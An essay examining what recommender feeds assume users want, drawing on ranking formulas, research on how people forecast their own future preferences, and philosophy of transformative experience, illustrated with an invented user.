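# What recommender systems should show people who do not know who they want to become

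## What does a feed take people to want?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (posts, videos, songs, articles) for each user of a service. The ordered list is called a feed. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, Spotify and Netflix all rely on recommender systems. Unlike a search engine, a recommender needs no query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives news as an example of why this matters, since people cannot search for an event they have not heard of. Netflix's recommender influenced the choice of about 80% of the hours customers streamed, according to a 2015 figure quoted in *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026).

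To choose items for someone, a system needs a stand-in for what that person wants, and platforms mostly use the person's past behavior. Some designers would rather feeds serve the person a user would like to be. This is hard because what people see can change what they care about, and because many people cannot say who they would like to be, if there is an answer at all.

### How a feed is made

Platforms keep their algorithms private, but the general outline is known. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced it together from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and found the same four steps on one service after another.

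Moderation comes first. Automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, such as nudity or copyright violations, or flag them to be ranked lower later. This step usually treats all users alike.

Candidate generation then cuts what remains, often millions of items, to about 500 that might interest one user. On a service built around following people, the candidates are mostly new posts from those accounts. Other platforms typically use a smaller version of the next step's model that needs less computation. The larger model never scores the items that the smaller one misses.

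In the ranking step, the platform gives each candidate a score meant to measure the value of showing it to that user at that moment, then sorts the list from highest to lowest.

Re-ranking adjusts the order so that the list works as a whole. Without it, posts about one political dispute might fill the top ten places. Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with capping how many similar videos can appear close together. The aim is often still engagement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) points out that a lack of variety may raise engagement today but undermine it over the long term.

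Some platforms no longer work in four steps. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has built a single generative model, OneRec, that produces a whole list of videos at once. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) reports that it matched the company's multi-stage system in live tests on apps with 400 million daily users. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports that the full version increased total watch time by 1.68%. How long people watched was still one of the main measures of success.

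### Scoring two posts

Most of the assumptions about what people want enter at the ranking step. Thorburn and colleagues use the name "value model" for the formula that produces the score. On the big platforms it is mainly a weighted sum of predictions about engagement, meaning anything users do that a platform can record: clicks, watch time, likes, comments, shares. The philosopher Étienne Brown quotes their simplified example in *Recommended Selves* (2026):

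Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the probability that this user will like this post if the platform shows it, and dwell time is how long the user is predicted to look at it. The platform gets these predictions from models trained on the past behaviour of the user and of people who behave similarly. The subtracted terms estimate the chance that the post belongs to a category the platform wants less of.

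Mara, an invented user, opens an app at eleven at night. The videos it could show her include a clip about a celebrity divorce and a short video essay about a novel. The predictions below are also invented, and dwell time is in minutes.

| Term | Weight | Gossip clip: prediction | Gossip clip: points | Novel essay: prediction | Novel essay: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
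| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Share | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| **Total** | | | **1.30** | | **1.02** |

The gossip clip ranks first because Mara will probably spend 36 seconds on it and only nine on the essay. She is more likely to like, comment on and share the essay, which also loses almost nothing to penalties, but the difference in dwell time outweighs this. If the weight on dwell time drops from 4 to 3, the clip scores 0.70 and the essay 0.87, so the essay ranks first even though nothing about Mara has changed.

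Thorburn and colleagues list several ways a platform can choose that weight. It may favour one kind of engagement, as YouTube does with watch time. It may search for the weights that best serve an overriding goal, such as keeping subscribers. It may also revise the weights when the interface changes, because a bigger "like" button attracts more likes and each like then means less. These are reasonable engineering decisions, but none of them requires anyone to find out what is good for Mara.

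Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reports that X published the working weights of its "For You" feed on 13 August 2026. In *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the blogger JOPR reads the code and counts about sixty predictions for each post, with weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, and reports are so rare that their tiny probabilities need a large multiplier to count at all. Some people therefore erred in concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. By December, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708, and the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72. Users of X can therefore register disapproval and have it count, but like everything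 else it enters the score as a forecast of what they will press.

### What Mara wants

Suppose Mara watches gossip clips most nights before bed. When a friend asks, she says she wants to read more. Lately she has also been lingering on rock climbing videos, though she has never climbed and can't say why they interest her.

Mara's pull towards the gossip clip is an actual preference, which is what a person is inclined to choose now, whether or not they approve of the inclination. "I want to read more" is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want when asked. A stated preference can be unambitious ("something funny tonight") and can match the actual one. An ideal preference is what a person now says they would like to want. Mara expresses one if she says she would like to be someone who reaches for the novel and doesn't miss the phone.

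A reflective preference is what Mara would want after thinking about her goals and values. She might conclude that twenty minutes of gossip is a decent way to rest after work, and that her mother was always the one who wanted her to read more literature. This preference may not exist until she has done the thinking, which makes it hard for a platform to measure.

The idea of ideal preferences owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose work Brown builds on. A first-order desire is a desire for a thing or activity, such as a clip or a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as Mara's wish not to want gossip. The standard example is an addict who tries to resist the drug and fails. Frankfurt calls him a "passive bystander" to the forces at work in him. Brown adds the example of a lawyer who went into law to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer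 enough to turn up every day, but she does not endorse that desire and would rather paint. Brown holds that being true to oneself is partly "volitional alignment", which means acting on the desires one endorses.

A second-order desire can be as thoughtless as a craving, so Brown seems too generous in describing second-order desires as the ones people endorse on reflection. Mara may wish not to want gossip only because a colleague sneered at it last week, and she might drop the wish after an hour of honest thought. A feed built on the ideals users report could therefore serve wishes they would not endorse on reflection.

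Climbing doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Mara lingers on posts about it, so perhaps she has an actual preference, but she has never mentioned climbing, thought about it or held an ideal about it.

### One video, six descriptions

A platform learns little from a pause, as an example adapted from Brown shows. Mara scrolls past a book review and then stops for twelve seconds on a climbing video. She may enjoy climbing videos and want more of them. She may have no preference between climbing and books, and the picture simply caught her eye. She may think climbing videos are a waste of time and prefer book reviews, or think both are a waste of time and want something else. Her partner may have spoken to her, so that she did not watch at all. Or she may have watched in irritation ("hate-watching") and be glad never to see another.

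In all six cases the platform records a skip and twelve seconds, and a system that learns only from such records will rank climbing higher in her feed. But the six descriptions contradict one another, and if most of them are considered one at a time, showing her more climbing is the wrong response.

More data would help with some of these. Interruptions are more or less random, so they average out over several hundred videos. If Mara starts visiting climbers' pages, an eye-catching picture no longer explains her viewing well. But two people can have the same viewing habit, one happily and the other with regret, and no amount of viewing data will distinguish them. Anger is also hard to tell from interest. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*, studied how X fills the "For You" page. The system put engagement ahead of everything else, and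 as 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) summarized the result, people got more of what they hate.

### Why platforms rely on behaviour

Even so, the case for behaviour is a good one, and its critics sometimes pass over it too quickly.

Behavioural data is plentiful and takes users no extra effort to provide. In *Who does not like dinosaurs*, Schnabel et al. (2020) distinguish implicit signals, which a system collects passively as people click and scroll, from explicit ones such as ratings, which take effort. People mostly don't make that effort. MovieLens, a film-rating site, put a question on its homepage asking members how they expected to rate films they had not seen, and Chen and colleagues found that 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts went unanswered. A feed that relied on Mara to fill in a form would probably never get her answers.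 In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) proposes a replacement for revealed preferences (preferences inferred from what people choose), but concedes that they are hard to displace because they are simple, universally applicable, robust and high-resolution.

Behaviour can also correct what people say about themselves. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, the psychologist Tom Stafford contrasts the music he claims to like with the record of what he plays, and explains why economists trust the record more. People say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger. They say they want independent bookshops in town but buy their books online. Stafford thinks the economists are only partly right, but Mara's remark about reading may be another case where what someone says differs from what they do.

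Behaviour can also reveal tastes that a person would never report. Mara would not have thought to mention her interest in climbing on any questionnaire. Brown describes people who learned something about themselves from what a feed kept sending them.

When people do answer, asking them adds information that the record lacks, at least about a specific film. Chen and colleagues had 551 cases, from 277 members, in which someone predicted a rating and then rated the film at least a day later. The members' guesses correlated 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's recommender and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger models that the researchers trained on the same rating data. Adding the guess to everything available to the models cut the prediction error by 26%. But the trained models did about as well as members at putting two of a member's own films in the right order, and as well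 or better when the films were old and had many ratings.

This result modestly supports asking people. The members were the few who answered and later watched, and they were predicting how much they would like a film. Someone can correctly predict that she will enjoy the gossip clip and still wish she didn't want it. The algorithms learned from star ratings, which are also deliberate judgments, so the comparison provides little evidence about platforms that learn mainly from pauses and taps.

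### What behaviour leaves out

The economist Amartya Sen raised the basic objection in the 1970s. As Brown presents it, Sen argued that an observer cannot work out people's preferences from their actions alone, because the same action can come from different states of mind. In Brown's example, a smoker lighting a cigarette may be enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen thought we need other sources of information to know which, "including introspection and discussion".

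Sen was writing about choices, which are stronger evidence of what people want than much of what a feed records. Someone who buys the cheap burger has seen the menu and the prices and has given something up. Mara paused for twelve seconds without paying anything or knowing what else was in the queue. Brown says that this sort of watching barely counts as a decision. If that is right, platforms have applied the economist's trust in choices to behavior that often isn't a choice.

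Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, make a broader criticism of how researchers justify recommender systems. Researchers usually say that these systems estimate users' preferences and then recommend items that are good for them. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this is a moral argument, since it treats satisfying preferences as the measure of how well someone's life goes. The argument needs an account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, but they find no coherent one in the field, only vague appeals to economic theories that later work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences has overturned.

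The platform infers that Mara prefers gossip because she watches it, and that gossip is good for her because she prefers it. Sen's argument weakens the first inference. The second can fail even when the first holds, because people sometimes prefer what is bad for them. Averaging over similar users fixes neither problem. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) gives the example of two people who go to the same places but weigh the burden of the journey against the pleasure of arriving quite differently, so their welfare differs even though their behaviour looks alike. The same paper warns that a system built on such signals inherits their biases and may amplify them through feedback, as each round of recommendations produces the behaviour used to make the next.

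A company could reply that it never promised to improve anyone's life and only wants subscribers to stay. That position is consistent, but a company that takes it can no longer defend itself by saying that platforms merely give people what they want. Critics still need to say what should replace engagement, because a ranking system has to rank by something. Stray and colleagues ask what social media feeds should optimise for instead.

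### Three problems

The answer depends on why Mara's behaviour and her wishes have come apart, and there are at least three possibilities.

Mara may know what she wants to want but fail to act on it. This is a common problem and a mild form of what addicts face. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their own screen time that they could not easily override. Nobody paid them to use the limits, yet 78% set binding ones and kept them through the final weeks, and the limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. If Mara has this problem, the platform could get the information it needs for a better feed by asking her. Researchers have begun to test feeds built on such answers.

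Mara may instead not know what she wants to want. Perhaps there is a fact about what would suit her, or about what she would endorse after enough thought, that she has not discovered. The lawyer in Brown's example cannot get to the root of her discontent until she sees that she does not endorse her wish to please her parents. Asking Mara is much less useful in this case. She will give an answer because people do when asked, but she may say "I want to read more" only because it sounds respectable, and a feed that followed her answer would be relying on a guess.

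Or people may not yet have a settled preference to discover. Brown contrasts Rousseau, who wrote as if the true self were already there for honest introspection to uncover, with critics in the line of Nietzsche, who reply that people make themselves by deciding what to care about. Psychologists have found that some preferences take shape only when somebody asks about them. Brown takes the middle position that people construct such desires, but can do it well or badly depending on how well they understand themselves. Mara's interest in climbing may be like this. She might become a climber or forget about it by spring. If her preference is still unformed, neither a survey nor a longer record of her viewing could measure it accurately, and the videos she happens to see next month may help shape the preference she develops.

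## How well do people predict what they will care about later?

When Mara tells a platform that she wants to read more, she is describing what she wants tonight. A feed that follows her wish may keep showing her novels for months, so its value to her depends partly on whether she will still care about them. Psychologists and economists have tested similar forecasts by asking people how much they will change in ten years, how an event will make them feel, and how long they will spend on their phones over the next three weeks. People predict their phone use fairly well. They are worse at predicting the other two, though probably not as bad as the best-known studies suggest.

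### Expecting to stay the same

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) named people's tendency to expect to change less than they actually do. The researchers surveyed more than 19,000 adults, nearly all of them recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the main studies, they randomly assigned people to answer questions about themselves either as they were now and had been ten years earlier, or as they were now and expected to be in ten years. They then compared the forecasts of people of one age with the memories of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life. For example, they compared what 30-year-olds expected of their thirties with what 40-year-olds remembered of theirs.

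Matching the ages matters because people may change less as they get older. The young adults in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but did not expect either trait to increase further. They were roughly right, since openness tends to level off after adolescence. Comparing each person's reported past change with their own predicted change would make this prediction look like a mistake.

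Even with the ages matched, people predicted less change than others remembered. Quoidbach and colleagues measured the gap with a standardised regression coefficient, where 0 means that predicted and remembered change were equal. It was −0.14 for personality (7,519 people) and −0.46 for values such as security and hedonism (2,717 people). It was −0.19 for preferences, based on asking another 7,130 people whether their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday had changed or would change. The gap for values and preferences was smaller among older people but still present among the over-fifties.

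The questions about favourites come closest to what a recommender system needs to predict, but they are open to an objection. According to Big Think, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that people can expect to change without knowing which of their favourites will change. Suppose Mara thinks each of her five favourites has a 30% chance of changing. Her best answer to each question is "the same", so she predicts no changes at all. Yet she should expect one or two to change, and there is an 83% chance that at least one will. Ten years later, people like her will remember 1.5 changes on average. The gap between zero and 1.5 would look like an illusion even though nobody had made an error.

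A detail in the supplement to the original paper suggests that this accounts for a good part of the result. People had answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", and the researchers collapsed the answers into "same" and "different" for clarity. On the four-point scale the coefficient was −0.06, which is still statistically significant but only a third as large as with two categories. We would expect this if many of the people who predicted "the same" were only leaning that way.

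The psychology writer Christian Jarrett raised a related problem in Jarrett (2013), *"The end of history illusion" illusion*. He notes that a person who expects to become either shyer or more outgoing, but can't tell which, does best to predict no change. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" or would change, without asking in which direction, and the predicted change was still smaller than the remembered change.

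Jarrett's main complaint was that the researchers compared predictions with memories instead of following people to see what happened. People might exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to check this with existing data on 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. In the French sample, the agreement was 0.51 between remembered and current personality, and 0.65 between predicted and current personality. So people seem to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little. However, the two samples took different personality tests, and the objection about direction also applies here, because cautious forecasts look more stable than outcomes.

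In the study's best-known finding, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play in the coming week. Only 170 people took part, and as Jarrett says, the second group knew things the first could not, since they had heard the later albums and some had perhaps already seen the band several times.

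### Following the same people

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) later did what Jarrett wanted in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*. They followed 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating students for the four months around graduation. At the start, the students described themselves and predicted how they would answer later. At the end, they described themselves again and tried to recall their earlier answers.

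Actual change exceeded predicted change by a standardised difference (*d*) of 0.72, where 0.5 conventionally counts as medium and 0.8 as large. It also exceeded remembered change (*d* = 0.51). As in the French data, predicted change was smaller than remembered change, but only slightly (*d* = 0.18). If this holds more widely, the original method understated the error in people's predictions, because it compared them with remembered change, which was also too low.

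The students mostly erred by expecting too much improvement. Across traits such as conscientiousness and emotional stability, half of those in the year-long study fell by 12 points on a 100-point scale after predicting an average gain of nearly 4. The other half rose by 13 points after predicting an average gain of about 8. Fewer students predicted a decline than experienced one. Molouki and colleagues suggest that people's hopes influence their forecasts. That would make it hard to interpret Mara's answer about who she will be, since she may be describing who she would like to be.

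Some of this "actual change" is probably noise. Someone who moves a slider to 70 one December and 62 the next may not have changed, and nobody could have predicted the difference. The short personality questionnaire behind those figures gave less consistent results over a two-week retest than the researchers' longer one, and on the longer one predicted change did not fall short of actual change. The claim that people underestimate how much they will change therefore seems broadly right, but the size of the error is uncertain. It may also differ between countries. The Psychologist reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found cultural differences in the illusion among about 5,000 middle-aged Japanese and American adults.

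People may mispredict what they will care about later partly because they believe that character is generally fixed. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The respondents rated personality traits as changing less than almost anything else. But in records of 166,971 people in four countries, average levels of these traits shifted about as much over a lifetime as life satisfaction, income or self-esteem, and often more. The respondents were judging people in general, so the study did not test how well people predict their own lives.

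### Feelings and passing states

*Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used three surveys of 2,390 American adults, taken about nine years apart. In the second survey, people rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted how they would rate them in ten years. About 36% expected too little change, 26% expected too much, and 38% got the amount right. Harris and Busseri take this as evidence against the illusion because most people did not underestimate change, although underestimates were still more common than overestimates. Adults under 60 tended to expect more satisfaction than they later reported, while those over 60 tended to expect less.

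Before they co-wrote the end-of-history paper, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert had spent years studying affective forecasting, the narrower question of how well people predict their feelings about a particular event. They argued that people typically overestimate how strong those feelings will be and how long they will last. In one of their studies, junior academics expected a tenure decision to affect their happiness for years, but people who had been denied tenure were about as happy as people who had received it. One explanation is that people imagining an event think about little else, whereas people living through it also think about friends, deadlines and housework.

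The psychologist Linda Levine and her colleagues replied in 2012 that part of the effect came from the questions. Researchers often asked people how they would feel about an event, and later asked them how they felt in general. Someone may correctly predict that losing an election will make her miserable when she thinks about it, and still report a decent mood two months later. When the later question also mentioned the event, people had predicted how strongly they would feel much more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert did not accept that this explained the effect away. The dispute matters for feeds because a person can be good at answering "Will you be glad you watched this?" and poor at answering "How will you feel tomorrow?", or the reverse.

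The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described another kind of error in 2003. They called it projection bias. People know that their tastes will change and in which direction, but they underestimate by how much, so the forecast lands somewhere between the future taste and the present one. In a simple version of their model,

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state.

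If α is 0, the forecast is accurate, and if α is 1, the person assumes that today's tastes will last. Suppose Mara is tired one night and is choosing something to watch on Saturday morning. A gossip clip is worth 8 to her now and will be worth 3 on Saturday, while a video essay is worth 2 now and will be worth 4. With α at 0.4, she predicts a value of 5.0 for the clip and 3.2 for the essay, so she saves the clip, but on Saturday she would rather have the essay. These numbers are invented, but experiments with food have found the same pattern. Office workers choosing a snack for the following week picked unhealthy ones more often if they were hungry when they chose.

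A choice alone does not prove that someone misjudged their future tastes. People buy more convertibles on sunny days, which looks like projection bias. But Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ask in *Digital Addiction* whether those buyers are wrong about how much they will enjoy the car or have different beliefs about future weather. Answering that requires a record of both what people predicted and what they did, which the paper's phone experiment provides.

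### Three weeks ahead on a phone

For the experiment on screen-time limits that Brown cites, about 2,000 American adults installed an app in the spring of 2020 that recorded their phone use. Allcott and colleagues focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. They let a randomly chosen 60% of participants set daily limits for each app.

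Of these participants, 89% at some point set a limit that would have restricted their use, and most of them kept one until the end. On average, they wanted stricter limits than they managed to keep to. If the limits had always stopped them, their use would have fallen by about 53 minutes a day from its earlier level. It fell by only 22, largely because most participants could postpone a limit and often did. They spent roughly half of the time they saved on other apps.

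The researchers also asked everyone to forecast their own use, after reminding them of their recent average and offering a small payment for forecasts within 15 minutes of their actual use. Participants who were given neither limits nor payments to reduce their use underestimated it over the next three weeks by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%. This average understates individual errors, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out and the researchers counted any miss of more than an hour as an hour. Even so, the average error is small compared with the 48 minutes a day that Allcott and colleagues' economic model attributes to self-control problems. The 48-minute estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but the forecasting error is also less than a third of the 22-minute effect of the limits, which does not depend on them.

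People could therefore predict most of the use they wished to cut. If Mara resembles them, she can predict fairly accurately that she will watch gossip clips next week, even if she wishes she wouldn't.

A second part of the experiment tested whether people understand their habits. For three weeks, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Participants predicted this well. They expected an initial cut of 52 minutes and expected some of it to last. But they hardly cut down before the payments began, even though they knew about them three weeks in advance and starting early would have made the paid weeks easier. Their early reduction was only 12% of what the model predicts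 for people who take their habits fully into account.

Allcott and colleagues treat this as a form of projection bias in which people know how their habits work but act as if they did not. This supports asking people questions, since participants could state a correct forecast that their behaviour did not reflect. A platform with only their viewing records would have missed that forecast.

These forecasts were easy, however, because use was fairly steady throughout the study. A person who repeated last month's figure would have done well. The volunteers were also not representative of American adults, and the pandemic had just begun. *Digital addiction*, a June 2026 brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, adds that short videos have become far more popular since the experiment and may be among the most engaging features of social media. TikTok was not one of the six apps. People may be worse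 at guessing how long they will stay on a feed of short videos, where the next clip starts without anyone choosing it, but the 2020 data cannot show whether they are. Minutes of use also don't show what people came to care about while they watched. Mara could correctly predict that she would spend an hour on the app without knowing that she would spend the spring wanting to climb.

### When the question shapes the answer

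People sometimes form a preference only when someone asks about it, whereas the tests described so far assume that the preference already exists and that researchers can compare it with a forecast. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews this research, much of which goes back to the psychologist Paul Slovic. People's answers depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them. In a standard demonstration, people choose a bet with a good chance of a modest win over a long shot with a big prize, and then set a higher selling price on the long shot. They seem to have had no fixed ranking of the two bets before they were asked.

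A survey about a feed could have the same problem. If a platform asks Mara to choose between climbing videos and book reviews, she may think about which is the better use of an evening, but if it asks her to rate each on its own, she may think about how much fun each one is. The two surveys could produce different feeds for her, and it would be hard to say which was accurate.

Choosing can also change preferences. In the usual experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The rating of the chosen item tends to rise, and the rating of the rejected one tends to fall. The economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this could happen even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, so two items with equal scores are rarely liked exactly equally. The choice reveals which one the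 person already liked better, and the second ratings are likely to shift in that item's favour. Experiments designed to remove this artefact have still found some real change in preferences. Kanwal and Tran report that this change occurs most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain.

This matters more for climbing than for gossip. Mara has watched gossip clips for years, and one more tap is unlikely to change how she feels about them. Her interest in climbing is new and vague. If the app offers her a climbing video and a cookery video and she picks climbing, the choice may itself make her a little keener on climbing, and the platform will then record that keenness as a preference she already had. The laboratory evidence is about deliberate choices, though, and most of what people do on a feed is less deliberate, so pausing on a video for twelve seconds may not change her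 tastes.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people about their preferences is itself an intervention. It can be a helpful one. Brown imagines that the lawyer who would rather paint became frustrated with her career only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in it, and she may be better off for having been asked. Being asked probably also contributed to the 22-minute reduction in the phone experiment. Participants gave their ideal screen time in surveys that then walked them through setting limits to match. Allcott and colleagues expect that the limits would have had less effect without those conversations.

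Even an accurate forecast of what someone will care about leaves open whether they approve of the change. The researchers mostly compared people's predictions with what they later felt, liked or did. Molouki and colleagues also asked their graduating students whether they saw each change in their personality or values as an improvement or a decline. The overall pattern was the same as when the researchers used other people's opinions of which changes were good, so some students had become worse by their own standards, often without expecting to. If Mara is going to change in that way, a platform might one day predict her later tastes correctly, but her own standards would give it a reason not to hurry her towards them.

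## Can someone judge a life they have not yet lived?

The people in these studies could have forecast better by taking more care, for instance by asking older friends how they had changed. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that more care would not help with some experiences, because nobody can know what such an experience is worth to them until they have had it. Her main example is having a first child. A smaller example would be Mara, who is thinking about spending her Saturdays climbing for a year and has watched a lot of climbing but never done any.

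### Paul's argument

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it, usually what the experience is like. She calls it personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. A transformative experience is both.

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) starts from decision theory, the standard account of rational choice. To choose between two options, a person lists the possible outcomes of each, estimates the value of each outcome, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. The rational choice is the option with the higher total. Paul accepts that people can only do this roughly, but even a rough calculation needs some value for each outcome.

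Paul then looks at how people decide whether to have children. Guides for prospective parents tell them to imagine the life and ask whether it would make them happy. Someone who decides this way is mostly judging the value of living through the outcome. To show why nobody can know this value beforehand, Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A scientist has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and learned all the physical facts about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she still learns what red looks like. Paul adds that she could not have known beforehand whether red would delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul thinks people without children are in the same position. Looking after a niece teaches them how to change a nappy, but not what it is like to have a child of their own.

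Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set the argument out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Some life decisions, such as whether to have a child, may lead to an experience that is epistemically transformative for the person deciding.
2. That person does not know in advance what the experience would be like.
3. Someone who does not know what an experience would be like cannot rationally judge how much value it would have for them.
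4. Someone who cannot judge that value cannot rationally choose between options when one of them leads to the experience.
5. So there are life decisions that people cannot make rationally.

The conclusion applies to staying childless as much as to having a child, because the comparison needs both values. Paul claims only that nobody can rationally decide for or against parenthood on the basis of what they imagine it would be like, not that parents are irrational.

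Paul argues that decision theorists' rules for choosing under ignorance don't help here. One cautious rule is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a salty Australian spread, can list disgust as a possible outcome, but to apply the rule they must also know how disgusting it would be. A correct guess wouldn't make the choice rational either, because the person had no grounds for it.

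Some philosophers reply that people have often already had an experience close to the new one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argued that someone who has brought up a much younger sibling has some evidence about what parenthood is like. Paul answered that having a child might not be transformative for such a person. This answer is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to apply. Whether climbing would be transformative for Mara depends on how closely it resembles things she has already done, and she may not know how close the resemblance is until she tries climbing.

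### Missing knowledge and changing preferences

Paul's argument so far is about missing knowledge. People can lack this knowledge even when they have no prospect of changing. Someone who tries Vegemite for the first time learns a new taste but keeps the same goals. People can also know exactly how they will change and still be unsure what to do.

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Richard Pettigrew gives the deliberately crude example of a man deciding whether to adopt a child. The man now values time with friends above time with family, but he knows that parenthood would reverse this preference. Adopting would give him more time with family and less with friends. By his present values he should not adopt, but if he does, his new values will favour the life he has chosen. He has all the facts, but decision theory doesn't specify which set of utilities he should use. Pettigrew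 would handle this problem by giving weights to a person's past, present and future selves.

*Big Decisions* (2006), by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, mentions a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He finally had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. He had correctly predicted how he would change, but he was glad to have the preferences he had not wanted to acquire. Ullmann-Margalit asks who is in a position to say whether he chose well.

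More information would help the person with the Vegemite, but it would not help this man or a platform that could already predict what Mara will care about next year.

### Uncertain about oneself

Some decision theorists avoid the problem of missing knowledge by treating utilities as just a summary of what a person already prefers. Pettigrew wants a theory that people can use while they are deciding, so he addresses the problem by treating their own utilities as one more thing they are uncertain about, like tomorrow's weather.

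Mara would stop trying to put a single value on "I spend a year climbing". She would divide that outcome into "I spend a year climbing and it is worth a great deal to me" and "I spend a year climbing and it is worth very little to me". She does not need to know what either would feel like. She needs a number for each and a probability, and she can collect evidence about the probabilities as she would for any other fact. The calculation is then the ordinary one:

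expected value of climbing = sum of (probability that climbing is worth *v* to her) × *v*

Suppose a year of ordinary Saturdays is worth 2 to Mara, which she knows from experience. A year of climbing would be worth 10 if she came to love it and −8 if she didn't. She finds a survey in which 70% of people who had tried it rated it highly and 30% rated it poorly, the same split that Pettigrew uses in an example about parenthood. With nothing else to go on, she takes those figures as her own chances:

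0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−8) = 4.6

This is more than 2, so she should climb. Then she learns that most of the respondents were keen on sport and early mornings, and she is keen on neither. Among the few who resembled her, only 40% rated the year highly:

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−8) = −0.8

Now she should keep her Saturdays as they are. She should take up climbing only if her chance of loving it is above about 56%. So she can decide without knowing what climbing is like, as long as she can tell whether her chance is above or below that.

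A lot depends on who counts as a person like Mara. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related worry raised by Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who has not decided about the epidural does not know that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is a half. Recommender systems face this problem constantly, since two people who watch the same climbing videos may differ in whatever determines whether they would enjoy climbing.

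The 10 and the −8 also have to be measured. Decision theorists often measure utilities by offering people gambles. Suppose a trip round the world is worth 10 to someone and staying at home is worth 0. If they are indifferent between going to Italy for certain and a 75% chance of the world trip, with staying at home as the alternative, then Italy is worth 7.5. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects that this method fails when the risk is part of what makes an experience valuable. Mountaineering is one of her examples, because climbers would value it differently if it were safe. Her objection is to a later version of Pettigrew's theory, but it affects any calculation that gets its numbers from gambles. It matters less for Mara if she only plans to climb on an indoor wall.

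### Is the choice still her own?

According to *Transformative Experience* (Villiger, 2024), a review of the debate, Paul accepts that other people's testimony can sometimes make such a choice rational, but she objects that it makes the choice inauthentic. She wants people to decide from their own point of view, by imagining the life and judging it, and a survey skips that step.

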